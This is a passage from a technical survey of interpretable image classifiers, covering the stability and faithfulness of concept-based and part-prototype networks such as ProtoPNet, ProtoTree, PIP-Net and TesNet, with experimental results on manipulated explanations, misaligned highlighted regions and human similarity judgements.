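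Someone who can modify the network itself can change its explanations far more drastically. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a recent bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. The best version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for the original, although the smallest version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. For one photograph of a least auklet, the most important feature was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight. In medical images, they showed that a manipulated network's explanation could hide the reason for a changed prediction or contradict it. These experiments show that high accuracy is poor evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces such explanations.

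Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks would be harder to manipulate in these ways, because training ties each concept to a human label and users can compare the named concepts with the image. But small changes to an image can still alter the concepts without changing the prediction. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for such changes that would remove a concept from the explanation. They succeeded for about 60% of the concepts they targeted, on digits, on CUB and on knee X-rays. They also give an example in which the predicted bone spurs increase greatly while the predicted severity of the arthritis stays the same, which could lead a doctor to treat a problem that the patient does not have.

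These are worst cases. When the search ignored the concept scores, it removed at most 4% of the concepts, though on the digits it also added many new ones. When the search used the scores, concepts were easier to remove if the network had learned them together with the final prediction (62–67%) than if it had learned them first and then kept them fixed (44–56%).

### Training the same network twice

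Explanations can also differ between two networks with the same design and training data. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Nauta and Seifert found little evidence on whether part-prototype networks learn the same prototypes with different seeds. For ProtoPool, one such network, its developers reported negligible differences in how the classes shared prototypes, but two runs could share them in the same way and still learn different prototypes.

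More direct evidence comes from networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Self-interpretable graph networks give each edge an importance score and base the prediction on the graph weighted by those scores. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with different seeds gave inconsistent explanations, and that this happened across a range of datasets and designs. They attribute the inconsistency to redundancy. If the penalty on large explanations is weak, an explanation can include edges the network does not need, and these can differ between runs. Combining several networks reduced the inconsistency, but redundancy was hard to eliminate.

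Earlier work on text found something similar. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that, on average, 40–60% of the most important units in an explanation differed between seeds.

Research on post hoc features suggests that smaller sets of features recur more consistently across training runs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down another network's internal values into features, only a few of which are active at once. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features recurred with a different seed when there were 512 of them, but only 54.5% did when there were 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives an average of 93.3% for an autoencoder with 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. If built-in concepts behave the same way, P5, the condition that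 a SENN have few concepts, may improve consistency as well as readability.

Starting from the same pretrained network may also make explanations more similar. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the concepts that a post hoc method found in bird classifiers. The average similarity was about 0.89 when two classifiers started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed for the final training, and about 0.80 when they started from different pretrained networks.

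Two training runs can produce networks that reach the same answer in different ways, so their explanations can disagree without either being wrong. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who treats an explanation as evidence about the world, such as a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule makes it toxic.

### Remedies and their costs

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies for unstable concepts but tested neither. One is to limit how fast the concept scores can change with the input:

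‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖

This is called a Lipschitz limit. Combined with P3, it ensures that near x the coefficients change by at most LK‖x′ − x‖, so the concept scores and the coefficients are both stable if L and K are small. But a small K also makes the concepts less sensitive to changes that matter. For example, a short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8, but the concept scores would hardly change.

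The other remedy is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to disturb its concepts as much as possible. Sinha and colleagues tried this on concept bottlenecks. The table compares networks trained on the same schedule with and without the altered images. Prediction error is the share of wrong labels for digits and birds, and the typical error in the severity grade for knees.

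| Dataset | Concepts removed, ordinary | Concepts removed, adversarial | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 51% | 18% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Birds (CUB) | 59% | 23% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Knee X-rays | 54% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without adversarial training as similar, which is hard to accept for the bird photographs. With adversarial training, the network misclassified seven more of them in every hundred, and the error in the concepts rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Nauta and Seifert report that adversarial training also made ProtoPNet more stable but less accurate.

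However, stability and accuracy can improve together. Huang and colleagues redesigned ProtoPNet so that its later layers preserved more information about where things are in the image and each prototype counted only towards its own class. Stability rose to between 64% and 72%, and accuracy rose from 78–80% to 83–87%. Among the networks they compared, the more accurate ones generally had more stable prototypes. Some instability therefore seems to come from poor matching, which a better design can fix without making the network less sensitive.

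### Whether an unstable explanation is unfaithful

When Zheng and colleagues altered the 9, the SENN still computed its output from the concept scores and coefficients it displayed. The explanation changed because the computation changed, so it was faithful for both images. LIME's explanation, by contrast, can change just because LIME tested a different random set of altered inputs. Nauta and Seifert accordingly treat correctness and stability as separate properties. They consider part-prototype networks correct by design, except for the pictures that represent the prototypes, but think the networks' stability still needs testing.

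A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. A method that highlights the first word of every review is perfectly stable but doesn't explain how the network classifies reviews. An unstable explanation lacks generality. It may describe exactly how the network graded one X-ray but not help predict how it would grade an almost identical one.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that faithfulness is tied to self-consistency. A network is self-consistent if it produces the same explanation again when given that explanation as input. The toy review program fails this test, because its extractor passes on nothing when the input is "very" alone. Whether "very" is therefore an unfaithful explanation depends on whether an explanation must be sufficient for the whole model f or only for the predictor g.

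In graph networks, the scores that change on the second run belong mostly to unimportant edges. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, explain that an edge's score depends partly on its surroundings, which change when the network runs on the weighted graph. They suggest that important edges keep their scores because they have evidence of their own. Strengthening the penalty on large explanations does not fully solve the problem. At the strongest penalty they tried on one synthetic dataset, even the important edges' scores became unstable, and accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%.

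One remedy is to run the network twice and lower each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed between runs. With the penalty strength set to 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 has changed by 0.5, so its score drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. An edge that scores 0.7 both times keeps its 0.7 and now ranks higher. This improved the explanations and added only about 4–6% to the computation. But the network did not use the corrected scores to make its original prediction. Either the network has to predict again from the new scores, which may change its answer, or the explanation becomes partly post hoc.

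## Prototype networks: how comparisons with training images produce a prediction

A prototype network explains its predictions by example. A birdwatcher might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like the one in a field guide. Similarly, a prototype network compares a new photograph with learned reference examples, scores its similarity to each, and computes its prediction from those scores alone. The extractor e produces the scores, and the predictor g combines them, usually in a weighted sum with the same weights for every input. The design is therefore closely related to the constant-coefficient network, so how well it explains a prediction depends on what the scores mean.

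### From whole images to parts

PrototypeDL, the network in which Zheng and colleagues changed the closest prototype, comes from a 2018 paper by Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and each prototype is a list of the same length that stands for a whole image. The network bases its prediction on the distances between the image's list and each prototype. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture for the user.

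Three of the same researchers soon replaced this design. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Comparing whole images is also crude, because two birds can have the same wing pattern and differ in everything else. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images and needs no decoder because each prototype comes from a training photograph.

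### How ProtoPNet computes a prediction

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which processes an image with small filters. The network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell contains a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that the filters compute from the image around that position. These 49 vectors are the image's patches.

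Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Every class gets ten, so a network for the 200 species in CUB has 2,000. ProtoPNet computes the distance d from every patch to every prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small number ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.1 and 1 give scores of about 9.2, 2.4 and 0.7, so one exact match counts about as much as 13 matches at a squared distance of 1.

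For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the image. Then it computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Here is an example with two species and two prototypes for each:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
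|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow's wing | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow's wing | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 3.1 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.4 for Brewer's sparrow, which correspond to probabilities of about 85% and 15%. All of the difference comes from the head prototypes, because the two wing prototypes score the same.

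### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional network and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Training minimises

L_y + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

where L_y is the prediction error. To compute the clustering loss, Clst, one takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its own class, and averages this over the images. The separation loss, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of other classes. If an image's closest patch is 0.1 from a prototype of its own class and 1 from a prototype of another, the image contributes 0.1 to Clst and −1 to Sep. Lowering the two losses pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the rest.

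In the second stage, projection, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest patch from any training image of the same class. The network can then show the user the image that the patch came from, whereas PrototypeDL could show only its decoder's reconstruction of the prototype.

Moving the prototypes could change predictions, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that the final weights are 1 and 0, as in the table, that each class has m prototypes, and that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. For an image that the network had classified correctly, the total for the right class then falls by at most

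Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other total rises by more than Δ. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. If the top two totals were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same. This guarantee is weak, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always more than 2. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is more than 6.9, so the theorem only covers images whose top two totals differ by more than 13.8.

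The third stage changes only the final layer's weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues added it to discourage the network from choosing one species merely because the bird did not look like another.

On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet identified 76.1–80.2% of the birds, depending on the convolutional network. Compared with the same networks without prototypes, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it rose for two of the six. Summing the totals from three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, but this leaves the user with 30 prototypes per class.

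### What later designs change

Each branching point in ProtoTree's decision tree checks for one prototype, using the similarity exp(−d²), which lies between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. The user can follow a path such as "this part is present, that part is absent".

ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). Each class has several slots, and training gradually assigns each slot one prototype from a common pool. A prototype's score is its highest similarity in the image minus its average similarity, so a prototype that matches the whole background equally well scores close to zero.

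PIP-Net converts the numbers in each patch's feature vector so that they are positive and add up to one. Each number is then the score for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. The weights in the final layer cannot be negative, and most are zero. PIP-Net can also abstain when it finds no confident match, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers on networks with part prototypes.

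TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of the distance between them. Other versions replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which each patch's representation can include information from all the other patches.

Accuracy has risen since 2018. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) trained several of these networks on CUB and reported accuracies of 83.9% for ProtoPNet, 82.5% for ProtoPool, 82.7% for PIP-Net and 86.8% for TesNet. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar figures for ProtoPNet (84.0%) and TesNet (86.2%) on cropped photographs. An ordinary network with the same convolutional layers reached 85.1%, and the best specialised black box in their comparison reached 89.2%. On this dataset, then, a prototype network loses little or no accuracy compared with a standard network. But Elhadri and colleagues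 found that most of the research concerns distinguishing similar categories in images, so these results may not hold for other tasks.

### The highlighted region

ProtoPNet shows the user two pictures side by side, a region of the new photograph and a region of the training photograph that supplied the prototype. The prediction doesn't use either picture. ProtoPNet draws them afterwards from the 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, smooths between the cells, and draws the smallest rectangle around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

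This procedure assumes that each cell in the grid describes the 32 by 32 pixel square at the same position in the photograph. But every convolutional layer widens the area that a cell draws on, and by the last layer a cell may depend on the entire image, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

They compared the enlarged grid with prototypical relevance propagation, a method by Srishti Gautam and colleagues, who had already noticed the imprecision in ProtoPNet. The method starts from one similarity score and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel has a share.

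To test the two methods, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the most highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured the fraction of the similarity score that remained. The table gives averages for test photographs. Lower numbers mean that the highlighted pixels mattered more to the score.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged grid | Relevance propagation | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
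| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged grid was barely better than choosing pixels at random. ProtoPNet did better on the bird images, probably because cropping them left less background to highlight by mistake.

Misplaced regions can make a sound network look biased. When regions were located with the enlarged grid, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches in test photographs were almost entirely on the background, with less than 5% of the region touching the bird. With relevance propagation, only 0.5% were. Elhadri and colleagues describe methods for repairing such networks by hand, in which people inspect the prototypes and remove those that seem to show irrelevant things. If the pictures are as inaccurate as ProtoTree's, people could remove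 prototypes that do respond to the bird.

Schlinge and colleagues use relevance propagation in their evaluation. Because this method is post hoc, the pictures in a built-in explanation then depend on the kind of technique that prototype networks were meant to replace. The similarity score is still the one the network used, and only the claim about which pixels produced it is an estimate.

Blacking out the highlighted pixels tests whether they are necessary for the score. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests whether they are sufficient. It defines spatial misalignment as the most that a prototype's similarity scores can change when only pixels outside the highlighted region are altered. The misalignment would be zero if the scores depended only on pixels inside the region.

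For each CUB test photograph, researchers took the prototype with the highest score, drew a rectangle around the top 10% of pixels, and searched for changes outside it that would lower the score. For ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, the rectangle moved, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoTree's scores fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy dropped further, from 82.5% to 70.4%. Like the altered digits in the SENN experiments, these are worst cases found by deliberate search. They show that the network can respond to pixels outside the rectangle, but not how much those pixels contribute to an ordinary prediction.

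As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues proposed processing each photograph a second time during training, with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalizing the network if the similarity scores change. They also covered random rectangles in the training photographs. The table shows the best version for each network, which for TesNet used only the random rectangles.

| Network | Fall in score, original | Fall in score, with remedy | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with remedy |
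|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

Much of the misalignment is therefore avoidable, and removing it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The second pass lengthened training by about 40%. ProtoPool improved least, and Sacha and colleagues suggest that its different way of scoring may be the reason. TesNet was the least misaligned from the start and remained so when they removed the special terms from its training loss, so they attribute its advantage to comparing directions instead of distances.

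Even an accurately placed region can be hard to interpret. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a ProtoPNet that estimated house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods. Each prototype's rectangle contained several things, so a user could not tell which had affected the estimate.

Researchers seldom check these explanations in medicine, where one that points to the wrong part of an image could mislead a doctor. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers that used prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful.

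### When the top prototypes do not settle the prediction

ProtoPNet computes its prediction for a bird from 2,000 similarity scores, but it shows the user only the highest few, typically ten. Those few may not be enough for the predictor g to determine the prediction, although the full list always is.

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, which they name for convenience:

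| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it a royal penguin. If the network shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. Photograph B gets the same explanation, but its totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it an emperor penguin.

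An abductive latent explanation rules this out. "Latent" refers to the network's internal values, and "abductive" is a term from logic for reasoning from a result to conditions that would account for it. For an image with predicted class c, the explanation is a set E of facts about the image's patches and prototypes such that

for every image x, if E is true of x, then f(x) = c.

The simplest way to find a set of prototype scores that guarantees the prediction is to list the prototypes from the highest score down. Every unlisted score must lie between zero and the lowest listed score. After each addition, an algorithm gives the unlisted prototypes the scores in that range that would most help a rival class, and it stops once the predicted class still beats every rival.

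For photograph A, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction. Once the list contains the royal's beak at 8 and the emperor's neck patch at 3, no other score can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the crests score 0. The totals are then 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so the network must predict royal. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs on the list because it limits how high the other prototypes can score.

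Other versions of the algorithm use geometry. If a patch is 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.5 from a second, then the patch must be between 1.3 and 1.7 from the second. One listed distance can therefore limit many unlisted ones. These versions list patch-prototype pairs, then remove any that are unnecessary for the proof.

Soria and colleagues applied the algorithms to ProtoPNets that had started with ten prototypes per class. With the simplest method, the average explanation needed 8.8 prototypes for MNIST digits, 24.9 for cars, 77.7 for breeds of cats and dogs, 239.3 for CUB birds, and 896.6 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Except on MNIST, ten prototypes were usually too few to guarantee the prediction.

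The explanations were longer when the network was wrong. For cars, they averaged 12.3 prototypes for correct predictions and 140.6 for incorrect ones. For birds, the version based on distances between prototypes needed an average of 671 patch-prototype pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 (49 patches × 2,000 prototypes) for incorrect ones. A long explanation might therefore serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong, even if it is too long for anyone to read.

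The length also depends on the design of the network. The 2026 follow-up, *Beyond L₂*, gives these averages for the simplest method:

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |

PIP-Net had the shortest explanations for birds but the longest for cats and dogs. A method that uses PIP-Net's many zero weights shortened the cat and dog explanations from 131 prototypes to 30. Soria and colleagues conclude that formal explanations are easier to produce when the weights are non-negative and mostly zero. This supports using a final layer like PIP-Net's, though 30 prototypes are still a lot to examine for one photograph.

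These figures probably overstate how many prototypes the predictions need, because the proofs let each unlisted score vary freely within its range, including in combinations that no photograph could produce. For photograph B, for instance, the combination would require a bird with a nearly perfect royal beak and strong signs of an emperor's beak and neck. If no such image exists, a shorter list might be enough, but the algorithm cannot determine this. A list is "minimal" here if removing any item makes the proof fail, even if no real image would get a different label.

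Still, the result shows that another bird matching ProtoPNet's ten displayed prototypes equally well is usually not guaranteed to get the same label, though someone who sees the list is likely to assume it would. The list accurately reports the highest scores but doesn't fully explain the prediction. A formal explanation fully accounts for the step from scores to prediction, but it doesn't make the highlighted regions more accurate.

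### Prototypes that collapse onto one region

Ten prototypes can also provide fewer than ten distinct reasons for a prediction, because several may match the same patch, such as the bird's head. The clustering loss does not prevent this, since it is low if each image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its class. When several prototypes match the head, the final sum counts it several times, and the user sees what looks like several pieces of evidence.

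Elhadri and colleagues consider the quality and number of prototypes the main problem in the field. They attribute many redundant prototypes to giving every class a fixed number. Sharing prototypes between classes, as ProtoPool does, reduces duplication, as does merging or pruning them after training, but none of these methods identifies the right number. A smaller set is easier to read, but a larger one lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes.

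Jia and colleagues attribute the similarity among a class's prototypes to neural collapse, in which a network that keeps reducing its prediction error late in training tends to give all images of a class nearly the same features. They argue that if the features of all patches from a class approach one vector, the class's prototypes will too. Penalties for similar prototypes help early on, but pressure to reduce the prediction error can outweigh them.

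Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes or AMP, makes identical prototypes impossible. The prototypes u₁, …, u_K of each class must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. In matrix form the condition is UᵀU = I, and the set of all matrices that satisfy it is called the Stiefel manifold. Each training step ends by restoring the condition exactly. The total for a class is

σ₁ max(u₁ᵀz)² + … + σ_K max(u_Kᵀz)²

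where each maximum is over the patches z of the image. The weights σ cannot be negative, and a penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, so each class can keep a different number of prototypes. Most bird images used three, and most car images used four.

With the same convolutional layers, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy on CUB and ProtoPNet reached 84.0%. When Jia and colleagues removed the right-angle condition, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2%, and its score for how consistently each prototype matched the same body part across photographs fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Diversity seems to have improved both the network's classifications and its explanations. But AMP's stability score was only 49.2 out of 100, so its matches often changed when the image changed slightly.

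Two prototypes can still match the same region of an image when the right-angle condition keeps their vectors distinct. For example, a patch with features (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 against the prototype (1, 0) and 0.64 against the prototype (0, 1), and it may be the best match for both. If neural collapse were complete and all patches were the same, every prototype would respond equally to every region. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for prototypes that respond over a wide area and one for prototypes whose regions overlap. They criticise soft penalties of this kind in earlier work, but here the penalties only have to separate the regions, because the right-angle condition already separates the vectors.

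AMP also gives up an advantage of ProtoPNet, whose prototypes, after projection, are identical to the feature vectors of real training patches. AMP keeps its learned vectors because replacing them with those of training patches would generally break the right angles. To explain a prediction, it finds the patch in that class's training images that responds most strongly to each prototype and shows it to the user, although the network never compared the new photograph with that patch.

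## Prototypes the network finds similar and people do not

Chen and colleagues modelled ProtoPNet's explanations on the way people point out that one thing looks like another. But the network measures similarity only by the distance between feature vectors, and two image patches can have nearby vectors without looking alike to a person.

### Why the two kinds of similarity differ

All three parts of ProtoPNet's training loss depend on class labels, and none measures whether a patch and a prototype look alike to people. Suppose a network has one prototype for foxes and one for wolves, and in a photograph of a fox, the closest patch to the fox prototype is at a squared distance of 2 and the closest to the wolf prototype is at 4. The fox prototype gets the higher score, so the prediction is right whether or not the patch looks like the prototype. The clustering loss falls as the distance to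 the fox prototype shrinks, but the network can shrink it by giving nearly the same vector to any features that foxes have and wolves lack, such as a white-tipped tail and a narrow muzzle.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained TesNet to distinguish seven kinds of cats, dogs and their relatives with one prototype per class. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. This was possible because the prototype of the right class only had to be a closer match than the other six.

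There is also indirect evidence, from networks without prototypes, that the training goal matters. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same network with different mixtures of two goals, predicting an image's class and modelling which images are likely to occur. They compared the resulting networks with people on six benchmarks, including one that involved judging which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. Neither the network trained only to predict classes nor the one trained only to model images was ever the closest to people.

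A better training goal might not close the gap entirely. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a kind of distance, because a distance is the same in both directions, while people's judgements of similarity depend on context and on which thing they compare with which.

### Moved heads and compressed photographs

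In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on the CUB bird dataset.

To find patches that only the network considers similar, researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype had a sensible match, such as a head with a head. They searched for faint noise that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere absurd, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received, and the network still named the right species. In a broader test, they tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes to any other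 part of the image. This worked for 99.5% of the 200 photographs tried on one network and 93.0% on another.

This is again a worst case found by deliberate search. The test in the other direction was more realistic. The researchers picked half of the species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs with JPEG, a common file format that discards fine detail, though people can barely see the difference. The networks identified 80–82% of the birds in test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% in the original test photographs. When the researchers replaced a compressed photograph with its original, the score of its best-matching prototype could fall sharply, and other prototypes often took the top places.

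The networks had evidently learned to treat compression as evidence of the species. Assuming they still recognised about 80% of the species whose photographs had never been compressed, the accuracies imply that they recognised only roughly 9–18% of the others once the compression was gone. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph only showed part of one bird beside a similar part of another, so a user could not learn from it that compression mattered.

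Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and describe their paper as a "call for caution". They are most concerned about medical imaging, where data may come from several machines and an absurd match is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Compressing a random half of the training images largely solved the JPEG problem, with accuracies of 75–77% on compressed photographs and 76–78% on the originals. But this only works if someone already suspects compression. Adversarial training cut the success rate of the noise from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% on the other, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points on both.

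### What a prototype responds to

Even when a match looks sensible, the user may not know what it is based on. If the prototype shows a white pelican's head, the network could be responding to the white feathers, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, found a way to check. They altered each photograph in five ways: they shifted its hue, lowered its saturation, lowered its contrast, warped its shapes, or smoothed away its texture. The importance of a property to a match is

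φ = g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's similarity score for the original photograph and ĝ is its score at the same position in the altered one. If the score falls from 5 to 2 when the hue changes but only to 4.8 when the shapes are warped, the match depends mainly on colour.

To describe a prototype in general, they averaged φ over all training photographs, weighting each by g because photographs without the relevant part would dilute a plain average. Suppose changing the hue lowers the score by 3 in a photograph where g is 5, and by 0 in one where g is 1. The plain average is 1.5, but the weighted average is (3 × 5 + 0 × 1)/6 = 2.5.

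Many of ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on the visual properties a person would expect, but others were misleading. One prototype showed red webbed feet, but it responded mainly to hue and hardly to shape, and it also matched red feet on other species. Another seemed to show a red eye, but its hue score was low, and its closest matches in other species were eyes, some of them black, with light and dark stripes around them. Several pelican prototypes looked much the same but depended on different properties, including shape, hue and texture.

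These scores are limited because the five alterations overlap, since smoothing away texture can also blur shapes, and because a prototype might depend on something that none of them changes. Nauta and colleagues also report that the scores from training photographs apply to test photographs, but they support this with a t-test that gave extremely small p-values, which normally indicate that two sets of numbers differ. The red feet and the striped eyes are better evidence because anyone can look at the matching photographs and see what they share.

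### What people judged similar

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two other methods on 950 people recruited online, 50 in each of 19 studies. For the two prototype networks, participants saw bird photographs with prototypes and their matched regions, and rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

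For ProtoTree, the correlation between the ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations. These were −0.25 in one study (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (p = 0.12), and neither was statistically significant. A negative value here seems to mean agreement, because the best match has rank 1. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes displayed. A sample that small could easily miss a real relationship, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence of a gap between the ratings and the scores.

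Participants also saw single predictions with their explanations and judged whether each prediction was right. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations did little to help people spot errors. In another task, which used photographs the network had classified correctly, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, a post hoc method. Guessing would give 25%. The comparison is rough because each method had its own display, and ProtoTree's participants had to make the last two decisions in the tree themselves. Still, it gives no sign that built-in explanations are more useful for this task than post hoc ones.

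Davoodi and colleagues criticised *HIVE* for covering only two prototype networks and one dataset, and for using fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. They also criticised its use of rectangles to mark regions, because a rectangle can include parts of the bird outside the network's heat map. In their own study, they compared six prototype networks on birds, cars, and the cats and dogs mentioned earlier. They outlined the exact area of the heat map and accepted only workers who had passed a qualifying test.

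In one experiment, participants saw prototypes from two methods and chose which one marked a relevant, identifiable part of the animal or car, or answered "both" or "none". In another, they saw two prototypes, each with the region it had matched in a new photograph, and chose which prototype was conceptually closer to its match, again with the options "both" and "none". The second experiment covered 1,984 comparisons and used the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction. The table shows how often participants accepted each network's prototypes and matches.

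| Network | Prototype shows a relevant part | Prototype and matched region are close |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of the matches it made between prototypes and new images. Sensible-looking prototypes are therefore poor evidence that the explanations of new predictions will make sense.

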